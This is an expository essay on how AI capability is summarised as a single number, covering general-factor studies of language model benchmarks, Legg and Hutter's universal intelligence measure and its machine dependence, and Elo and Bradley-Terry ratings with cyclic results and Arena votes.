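A relationship between two traits across a group of people can be reversed within each person. Faster typists usually make fewer errors than slower ones because they have had more practice, but when any one typist speeds up, their errors increase. A single skill factor therefore describes the differences between typists well but wrongly predicts how each typist's errors change with speed.

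A general factor also depends on differences between the systems tested. If we tested a hundred copies of one language model, their results would differ only by chance, so a factor analysis would find no general factor, even though each copy could translate, program and do arithmetic as well as the original. A general factor score therefore measures where a system stands within a sample, and we can learn little from it about how any one system works.

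### Two early studies of language models

To apply factor analysis to AI, researchers treat each language model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), by its own account the earliest study of this kind, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. A method that balances how well a set of factors fits the data against how simple it is suggested three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next piece of a text). Together the three accounted for 82% of the variance.

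Some evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, a stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). GPT-NeoX, for instance, had the highest score for language modelling but a below-average score for reasoning, while the version of InstructGPT with the highest reasoning score was well below GPT-NeoX on language modelling. However, the sample of 29 models was small for this method, and the factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also produced three factors.

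In a 2024 study in the journal *Intelligence*, Ilić and Gignac examined far more models. They started with 3,862 from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. They had planned a statistical model with four broad abilities and a general factor above them, but it gave impossible results. A one-factor model also fitted poorly, although people often cite the study as evidence for a single factor. The researchers accepted a model with a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

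The studies' results differ partly because they used different tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measure text prediction directly, and these make up most of their language modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac included no such tasks, and nine of their 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They acknowledge that using such similar tests may have inflated the general factor.

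The two studies also use different statistical models. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate, and the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. A general factor could summarise those correlations, but the researchers did not add one. Ilić and Gignac used a bifactor model, which divides each result between a general factor and a more specific one and requires the two to be uncorrelated (*AI Cartography*, 2026). This makes the general factor's share easy to identify, but *AI Cartography* describes the structure as unlikely for human abilities. The two studies may be describing much the same pattern of correlations in different terms.

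Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Intelligence tests are supposed to pose new problems, but language models may have already learned much of the material in the benchmarks. High scores could then show achievement, as they do on a school exam.

### Size, date and the studies of 2026

Developers choose how many parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) a language model has, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. People have no equivalent property. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factors in the earlier studies are largely proxies for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicts.

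Size thus explains some of the positive manifold but leaves much of it unexplained. Ilić and Gignac likewise found that parameter count accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in their general factor. Scale could still play a larger role, because it also includes training data and computation, which can differ greatly between models of the same size.

Kearns also questions whether language models form a population that researchers can sample the way they sample people. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and models change so quickly that a factor found one year may be gone the next.

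Krakauer analyzed 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks and found that the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. Newer models are better at most things, so he removed the average upward trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The share fell to 77%. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be unusually good on the others, a pattern that progress over time does not explain.

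Krakauer then removed the general component and correlated the leftover scores to look for further structure. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general component had hidden. The average is not good evidence for this. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general component, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Two benchmarks of hard mathematics and science remained positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and programming (0.53). He also reports that the general component weakened to 64% among models released after September 2024, but he had only four of these.

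Other work from 2026 also finds a strong first factor, and some of it finds further factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a single factor explains almost 70% of the variance in a collection of results called WILD. A comparison with random data supported up to three factors, and the study used three to predict scores.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) measures creativity in 83 models across six domains. One factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance in the domain scores. After the researchers subtracted the part of those scores that a measure of fluid reasoning predicts, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance. So either creativity has a common factor of its own, or that measure captures only part of general ability. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be for single tasks, because averages over many tasks correlate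 more strongly.

A general factor gives little information about abilities that its benchmarks don't test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, confirmed a general factor in 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, then gave ten recent models adapted versions of psychological tests. One test requires the model to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. In one setting of this test, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.631 when given the boxes only as an image and 0.989 when the image came with a text description, although the text added no new information about the boxes. People's scores did not differ significantly between the text and image versions.

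### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, which it also uses to build a single capability index. Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on these data in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had no score on a benchmark, he estimated one from the five most similar models, which may make the results look more uniform.

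The first component captured about half the variance. The weights Burnham lists for it are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average. Krakauer's figure was much higher, at 90%, but the two are hard to compare, partly because the share depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of K benchmarks has correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With r = 0.5, that is 60% for five benchmarks and about 51% for thirty-nine. Burnham's set also covers vision and computer use, which Krakauer's five benchmarks do not.

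The second component was of borderline significance when Burnham compared his components with those from random data of the same shape. It gives positive weights to benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, for example by doing office work or using a computer, and negative weights to two vision benchmarks and a very hard mathematics benchmark. A colleague to whom Burnham showed the component recognised it as Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

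Claudiness may help to identify systems without ranking them, because a high value suggests who made a model but does not mean the model is better. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, though, and a component this weak might not appear in newer data.

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. This is close to Spearman's g. In a "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities each take separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of this work at once and the scores rise together. The correlations then come from the developers' budgets and priorities. This explanation has no close parallel in Thomson's theory or in the mutualism model.

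Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Burnham counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, although they might spend as much even if what a model learns from such data carries over well to other tasks. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. In a deep world, the general component should predict its results. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

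The answer affects how widely a ranking applies. In a deep world, the model with the higher general score is more likely to do better on any task nobody has tested, while in a contingent world this is true only for the kinds of tasks developers have chosen to work on.

### How often two benchmarks agree

Epoch AI has also published the correlations between individual benchmarks. It uses rank correlations, which compare the order of the models and ignore the gaps between their scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

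One can convert the correlation into the chance that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

r = 2 sin(π × 0.73 / 6) ≈ 0.746,

and the chance of agreement is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π ≈ 0.77.

Two typical benchmarks therefore rank a pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. The figure is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories. Ten models form 45 pairs, so two typical benchmarks would rank about ten of those pairs in opposite orders.

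Adding a third benchmark lowers agreement further. For any pair of models without ties, either all three benchmarks rank the models in the same order or exactly two do. If any two benchmarks agree on 77% of pairs, all three agree on (3 × 0.77 − 1)/2, or about 65%. In the remaining third or so, each model beats the other on at least one benchmark. Some of these disagreements are due to chance, especially between models with nearly equal scores, so the share of pairs in which each model is really better on some benchmark is probably smaller.

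The choice of models has the opposite effect, making the benchmarks look more consistent than they are for a buyer comparing current products. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period correlate more strongly. One of its benchmarks includes models from 2019 to 2025, while another includes only models released since December 2024.

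This effect could be large. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.3 among models of the same age. If older and newer models are included, and age affects both benchmarks equally and doubles the variance of each, the correlation rises to (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Under the same normal assumption, the two benchmarks rank the models in the same order for about 73% of all pairs, but for only about 60% of pairs of the same age.

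## Universal intelligence: a single score defined by formula

A general factor score, like an IQ, measures a system relative to a sample, so it can change when the sample does. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the field. They condensed experts' informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula that gives every possible agent a number.

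### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

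The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of play. Each μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

That limit addresses how to compare early and late rewards. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second pulls ahead after round 640. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose one time horizon for all environments. Because total rewards are limited, late rewards must be small in every environment, and how small they are in each one determines how much they count.

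K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weight depends only on the length of this shortest program, not on how hard the environment is. An environment with elaborate rules can be complex but still easy, because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

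Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting the simple pattern, as an intelligent agent should. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

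### Why they call it general and unbiased

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against some simple agents. A random agent should score low, because it exploits no pattern. An agent that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation should score higher, and agents that also remember more history or plan two steps ahead should score higher still. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue should score below the agent with the table, because it only plays chess, which takes many bits to describe. If the description took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10⁻³⁰¹ to Deep Blue's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It weights computable environments as the formula does and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

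They call the measure general because it covers every computable environment. They argue that it is unbiased by contrasting it with human intelligence tests, whose designers must decide which kinds of problem to include and how much weight to give each. Culture influences both decisions. Universal intelligence includes every computable problem and derives the weights from computation, which belongs to no culture or species. All the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, but the programs they need can differ in length, and the weights depend on length.

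### How a change of machine reverses the order

Suppose there are only two environments. On one machine, the first takes one bit to describe and the second takes two, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
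| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.5 |

A ranks first on one machine and B on the other, although neither agent has changed. Neither dominates the other, so the weights decide.

Legg and Hutter list objectivity among the measure's properties, but they acknowledge that changing the machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They note a partial safeguard: any universal machine can imitate any other by running a program of fixed length, so changing the machine multiplies or divides each weight by at most a constant. This protection is weak, because if two machines each need 10 bits to imitate the other, a weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024. The order of two agents is then certain to stay the same only if one scores more than a million times as high as the other. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but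 they did not prove it.

### How far a score can move

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can move a score across almost the whole scale. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards and gives scores between 0 and 1.

One of their constructions depends only on an agent's first action. Suppose AIXI, built for one particular machine, starts with "left". In one possible environment, starting with "left" brings a reward of 0 forever and any other first action brings a reward of 1 forever. A different choice of machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and leave 0.001 for all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

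Conversely, for any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which its score is as close as you like to the maximum. On that machine, a very short program describes an environment that gives zero reward for ever after any departure from the agent's behaviour, so even the best possible agent can do little better than copy it.

If only the first m rounds count, some machine also removes the ranking altogether by giving all agents the same score. For an agent with two possible actions, each program on this machine starts with m bits that specify the rounds in which to swap the two. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so the agent's actions don't affect its average reward.

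Leike and Hutter regard the machines in the last two constructions as unnatural, so a defender of the measure can reasonably reply that nobody would choose them. However, the ranking in the toy example reverses without such extreme machines, and two sensible machines could also rank agents with similar scores in different orders.

Another of their results rules out ranking the agents by dominance, which would need no weights. If two agents behave differently, there is a point in some history where they first choose different actions. One computable environment can lead them to that point and then reward the first agent's choice forever and punish the second's, while another can do the opposite. So no agent dominates another across all computable environments, whereas in the altered table of four tasks, C still dominated B whatever the weights were. Legg and Hutter made their measure as general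 as they could by including every computable environment, but as a result the order of any two agents depends on the weights.

### Attempts to restrict the machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. A related proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine using a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate in the same way. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Requiring short programs also gives little protection against rigged machines. One of their rigged machines makes AIXI act as a given agent would, as long as AIXI expects a reward of at least 0.001, and this machine needs at most ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable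 set of weights he was looking for does not exist.

The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction. Changing the machine causes a predictor that uses these weights to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because the predictor sees what happens and can correct itself. But an agent that avoids an action for fear of endless punishment may never learn that the fear was groundless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI can have no guarantee like the predictor's.

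In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose a more specific restriction. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and give each environment a mirror image, in which rewards and punishments trade places. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image when measured on that machine. On a symmetric machine, altering an agent to mistake rewards for punishments and vice versa reverses the sign of its score. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way after this change, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

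This gives the scale a meaningful zero and rules out some arbitrary machines, but it doesn't single out one machine. Alexander and Hutter's proof shows how to make any machine symmetric, so a machine that favours chess and one that favours translation each have a symmetric version. They suggest that dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", because a tester could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are easy to program. Deep Blue might then score higher than the table-keeper. If so, the formula defines a family of scores, and whoever picks the machine decides which kind of intelligence the number measures.

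### Unlike agents with equal scores

Even after everyone has agreed on a machine, different agents can get the same score, so the score does not identify an agent. On a symmetric machine, an agent that always presses the same button and one that follows a long, complicated sequence of actions both score 0 if they ignore rewards. In the toy case with weights 1/2 and 1/4, an agent that earns 2/3 in both environments scores 0.5, the same as agent A, which does very well in one and poorly in the other.

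*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to produce ties. An agent could toss a coin at the start of each environment, then behave like A throughout if it lands heads or like B if it lands tails. This agent earns 0.55 on average in each toy environment, so it scores 0.4125, halfway between A and B. The researchers proved that, for any agents and any odds, the mixture's score is the average of the agents' scores weighted by the odds, and that a single agent with no coin can reproduce the mixture's performance. With the right odds, a mixture of a brilliant agent and a terrible one can therefore tie with any mediocre agent that scores between them.

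They also proved that, under mild technical conditions, any such weighted measure equals performance in a single environment, up to a constant factor. Roughly, this environment picks one of the others at random, with odds set by the weights, and the agent plays it to the end. In this sense, universal intelligence is a score on one extremely broad benchmark.

Nobody can run that benchmark exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest description requires ruling out every shorter program, and some run so long that no general method can tell whether they will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a procedure can approach the true value but in general can't tell how close it has come.

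Legg and Hutter suggested that testers could generate random programs as environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. This test would be usable and would have a clearer rule for choosing tasks than most benchmarks do. However, it would cover only a finite sample of environments, and the testers would still have to choose a programming language.

### An election among environments

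Samuel Alexander, lead author on the two papers about symmetry and mixtures, had earlier proposed ranking agents without scoring them. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), he objects to Legg and Hutter's measure because it depends on the machine and favours agents that do well in simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score.

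Alexander's alternative treats environments as voters. Each votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. Winning by 10,000 counts the same as winning by 0.00001. He defends this by arguing that any environment has a twin with the same rules and all its rewards multiplied by 10,000.

With finitely many voters, Arrow's theorem would stand in the way of a reasonable voting rule. With infinitely many, some rules satisfy Arrow's demands and still give no single voter control. Each such rule corresponds to a free ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of environments that count as winning blocs. The list has to meet these conditions:

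- The empty set does not win.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc also wins.
- The overlap of two winning blocs wins.
- Of any set and the set of all other environments, one wins.
- No single environment wins alone.

Alexander proves that this gives a complete ordering of the agents. For any two agents, exactly one of three sets of environments is a winning bloc: those where the first does better, those where the second does better, or those where they tie. If A does better than B throughout one winning bloc, and B does better than C throughout another, then the environments common to both also form a winning bloc, and A does better than C in all of them.

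The proof applies only to deterministic agents and environments. It also needs a free ultrafilter, and although free ultrafilters exist, logicians have proved that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander says that his comparisons are of no use for concrete calculations. The conditions also imply that no finite set of environments can decide a comparison, so two agents could differ on every test that anyone will ever run without the results affecting their order. A different ultrafilter may also give a different order, so the method still depends on a convention, with the ultrafilter in place of the reference machine.

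It also allows different agents to tie. Suppose a team acts as agent A when the first observation is an even number and as agent B when it is odd. Either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning bloc, so the team always ties with A or with B, even though it may behave differently from that agent in infinitely many environments.

Alexander also proves that no single deterministic environment is enough to measure intelligence. For any agent, a second agent could blindly repeat the same actions in that environment and earn the same reward. The later result about a single broad benchmark is consistent with this, because that benchmark picks its environments at random, so a fixed list of actions would usually fail.

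### Whether real numbers are enough

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) asks whether real numbers can measure intelligence accurately. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that adding any positive number to itself enough times eventually gives a total larger than any other given number. Some things that people compare lack this property, such as how quickly programs' running times grow. For large inputs of size n, a program that takes n² steps is much slower than one that takes n steps, and one that takes n³ steps is much slower again. The same is true of each higher power of n, yet a program that takes 2ⁿ steps is eventually much slower than any of these programs.

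Alexander calls a measure accurate if there is some fixed gap r such that one thing is significantly less than another exactly when its number is lower by at least r. He proves that no accurate measure exists for a ladder like this one. If r is 1 and the bottom rung is at 0, the next rung must be at 1 or higher, the one after that at 2 or higher, and so on. The item above the whole ladder would then need a number larger than every whole number.

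The proof is sound, but it applies to intelligence only if agents form such a ladder, with each significantly more intelligent than the last and another agent significantly above them all. Alexander does not prove that they do, and lists intelligence among his speculative examples, along with musical beauty. Most of the paper is about whether real numbers are adequate as rewards.

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he had already tried a richer kind of number, the computable ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers to infinite ones. An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose code the agent knows to be a code of a computable ordinal. The definition is exact, but it covers only idealised agents and one narrow kind of mathematical knowledge.

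Even if intelligence forms such a ladder, real numbers can still put the agents in the right order. The rungs can go at 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with the agent above them at 1. Real numbers can also represent any complete ordering of agents that are computer programs. One can list all the programs and give each new agent a fraction above those it beats and below those that beat it, because there is always another fraction between two fractions. But the gaps between scores on the ladder are not meaningful, since they shrink towards zero although each step is a significant improvement.

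## Game and arena ratings: one number from wins and losses

A universal intelligence score depends on how much weight each environment gets. A game rating requires no such weights because it uses only the results of matches between the systems. Chess players have had such ratings for decades. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website that ranks language models, applies the same mathematics to visitors' votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

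### From strengths to ratings

Most of these ratings rest on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player i a positive strength γᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

The odds that i beats j are then γᵢ/γⱼ. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 6, 2 and 1. A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Because odds multiply along any chain of players, the model can predict matches between players who have never met. Real results may not follow this product rule.

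The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts strength on a logarithmic scale:

Rᵢ = 400 log₁₀ γᵢ + constant.

Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

A 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. In the example, A is 191 points above B and B is 120 above C, so A is 311 above C. Elo's method updates the ratings after every match, in proportion to how surprising the result was. With the usual step size of 32, a player who is 100 points ahead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. Arena-style leaderboards instead fit all the ratings at once to all the votes. Some benchmark indices use a similar equation with a test in place of the opponent.

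### A ratio scale of winning odds

Doubling every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between strengths. *RankJudge* (2026), which rates language models used as judges, therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and sets the average strength to 1. Squaring the strengths would change the predictions, turning odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. Strengths thus meet Stevens's condition for a ratio scale, and a model with twice its opponent's strength has 2 to 1 odds of winning.

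The Elo scale turns ratios into differences. Only the differences are meaningful, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models that play games, sets the weakest model's rating to 0. When new models join, it instead keeps the average rating of the unchanged older models fixed, so that the additions don't shift every rating.

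Equal steps on this scale correspond to something we can count, which is true of few capability scores. But we count wins in only one kind of contest. Suppose one player beats another at odds of 2 to 1 in single games. In a best-of-three match the odds rise to 20 to 7, or nearly 3 to 1, although neither player has improved. The model can't be exactly right for both formats. Suppose it fits single games perfectly, and A beats B and B beats C at 2 to 1. The product rule then gives A odds of about 8.2 to 1 against C in best-of-three matches, but the true odds are about 8.6 to 1.

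The ratio also does not measure ability outside the contest. A chess player who beats another at 10 to 1 may be no better at Go. Ratings alone cannot show whether the whole field is improving, because rating differences stay the same if all players improve without changing their odds against each other.

### Rock, paper and scissors as players

Suppose three players compete at rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each wins one of its two matches. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that all three therefore get the same Elo rating, which predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match. Every prediction is wrong, because paper always beats rock, scissors always beat paper and rock always beats scissors. The ratings also don't distinguish the players, although no two of them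 behave alike.

Now let a second scissors player join. Everyone plays everyone else equally often, and the two scissors players split their matches with each other. Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, which gives these ratings relative to the average:

| Player | Wins per three matches | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2 | +92 |
| Scissors | 1.5 | 0 |
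| Second scissors | 1.5 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | −92 |

Rock has risen to the top and paper has dropped to the bottom, though no player has changed. The ratings now give rock a 74% chance of beating paper, even though rock always loses to paper. If a second paper player had joined instead, scissors would be on top.

This could not happen if all the results, including the newcomer's, fitted the Bradley-Terry model. The newcomer's matches would be consistent with the existing players' strengths, so the gaps between those strengths would stay the same. When the results break the product rule, the ratings depend on who else is playing. This matters even if nobody cheats, because AI companies routinely release several versions of one model.

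### Splitting results into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split a table of results into a part that ratings capture and a part they can't. They convert each chance of winning into log odds, which we can write in Elo points. A player's rating is the average of its log odds against every player, counting a zero for itself. The difference between two players' ratings is the transitive part of their result, and the rest is the cyclic part.

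Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 63% of the time. On the Elo scale, these are leads of about 240, 150 and 90 points. Each system's average lead over the three systems, counting deficits as negative and its lead over itself as zero, is 110 for A, −30 for B and −80 for C.

| Match | Chance of winning | In Elo points | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
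| A against B | 80% | 240 | 140 | 100 |
| B against C | 70% | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| C against A | 37% | −90 | −190 | 100 |

The cyclic part gives each player the same advantage over the next one around the circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. If the points in the third column added up to zero, there would be no cyclic part and the ratings would reproduce every result. Ratings fit a full table exactly when this sum is zero for every set of three players. A cyclic part doesn't imply that the players beat each other in a circle. In this example they still have a clear order, because A usually beats both of the others and B usually beats C.

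Ratings have limited flexibility to fit such patterns. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that n players form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability, but only n − 1 rating differences are free to vary. For 100 players, that means 4,950 win probabilities and 99 free rating differences.

To capture more, Balduzzi and colleagues propose a multidimensional Elo rating. In its simplest form, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, a and b, and

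P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of everything inside the brackets, so the two players' chances of winning still add up to 1. For rock, paper and scissors, the ratings are all zero and the points (a, b) are evenly spaced around a circle. The extra terms then give each player an advantage over the next one around the circle.

One test of the multidimensional rating used eight Go programs, seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen. Three of them formed a cycle. The AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, beat the version with a policy network, which suggests moves, in 70% of games. The policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. The multidimensional rating picked the right favourite in all three, predicting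 win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. It had a lot of freedom to fit the results, because it used 24 numbers, three per program, for only 28 pairs.

The extra numbers improve predictions but don't stop copies from affecting the ratings. To fix this, Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which measures each player against a mix of players that nobody can beat on average. For rock, paper and scissors, the mix is a third of each. When the second scissors player joins, the two scissors players share one third, so all four players tie. Nash averaging stops rock from rising, but it can't rank the players because their results give no reason to put any of them first.

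### Where cycles occur in real games

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of cycles at that level. The worst and best strategies form few cycles. Most cycles lie in the middle, where there are many styles of play and each has weaknesses that another can exploit.

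They measured this by sorting strategies into layers. The top layer contains the strategies used in an unbeatable mix. Removing that layer and finding an unbeatable mix of the remaining strategies gives the next one, and the process repeats until none are left. Rock, paper and scissors form a single layer of three. If each player instead beats everyone ranked below them, every layer contains one player. The researchers found the predicted shape in nine games. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the same shape in over 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) between people, with much stronger cycles at middling ratings than at high or low ones.

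Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Two strategies can use their early moves to identify themselves while both can still win, and the one that is supposed to lose then loses on purpose. Even noughts and crosses allows a set of 47 strategies with any chosen pattern of wins, losses and draws between them. Few people would play such artificial strategies, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that they affect ordinary tournaments. The measurements are better evidence of whether they do. If AI systems compete in a similar way, a single rating should order the strongest systems more reliably than average ones, but evidence from board games can't show that this is true for conversation.

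Elo can also misrank players who have a clear order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players, of whom the first narrowly beats both others and the second nearly always beats the third. If a narrow favorite wins 55% of the time and a near-certain one 95%, and each player plays the other two once, the first player expects 1.1 wins and the second 1.4. Elo therefore rates the second player about 77 points above the first and gives the first a 39% chance of beating the second, when the true chance is 55%.

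Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the ranking. The first player is the better choice for a title match against either opponent at its best, while the second wins more matches against this field. These two purposes can require different rankings only when results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

Bertrand and colleagues repair the order by giving each player a consistency v as well as a strength u, so that

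P(i beats j) = σ(vᵢvⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)).

A very consistent player nearly always beats weaker opponents and nearly always loses to stronger ones. As long as every v is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so u alone ranks the players, but predicting how often they win requires both u and v. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) explains how this method differs from the multidimensional Elo rating, which fits an ordinary Elo part first, then models what is left over.

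They tested the method on more than 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Chess came out fully transitive when they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft remained less transitive even with more than 200 meetings per pair. The chess players were all highly rated, and the spinning-top model would predict few cycles at that level.

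### Votes between language models

On Arena, a visitor types a request, sees two models' answers side by side and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), the site chooses which pairs of models to compare and ranks the models by their Bradley-Terry scores. By convention, a tie counts as half a win for each model.

The ratings measure which answers people prefer, but not whether the answers are good. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 17.0% are "both are bad" and 18.7% are ties. A "both are bad" vote gives useful information about quality, but it can't raise one model above the other because it favours neither.

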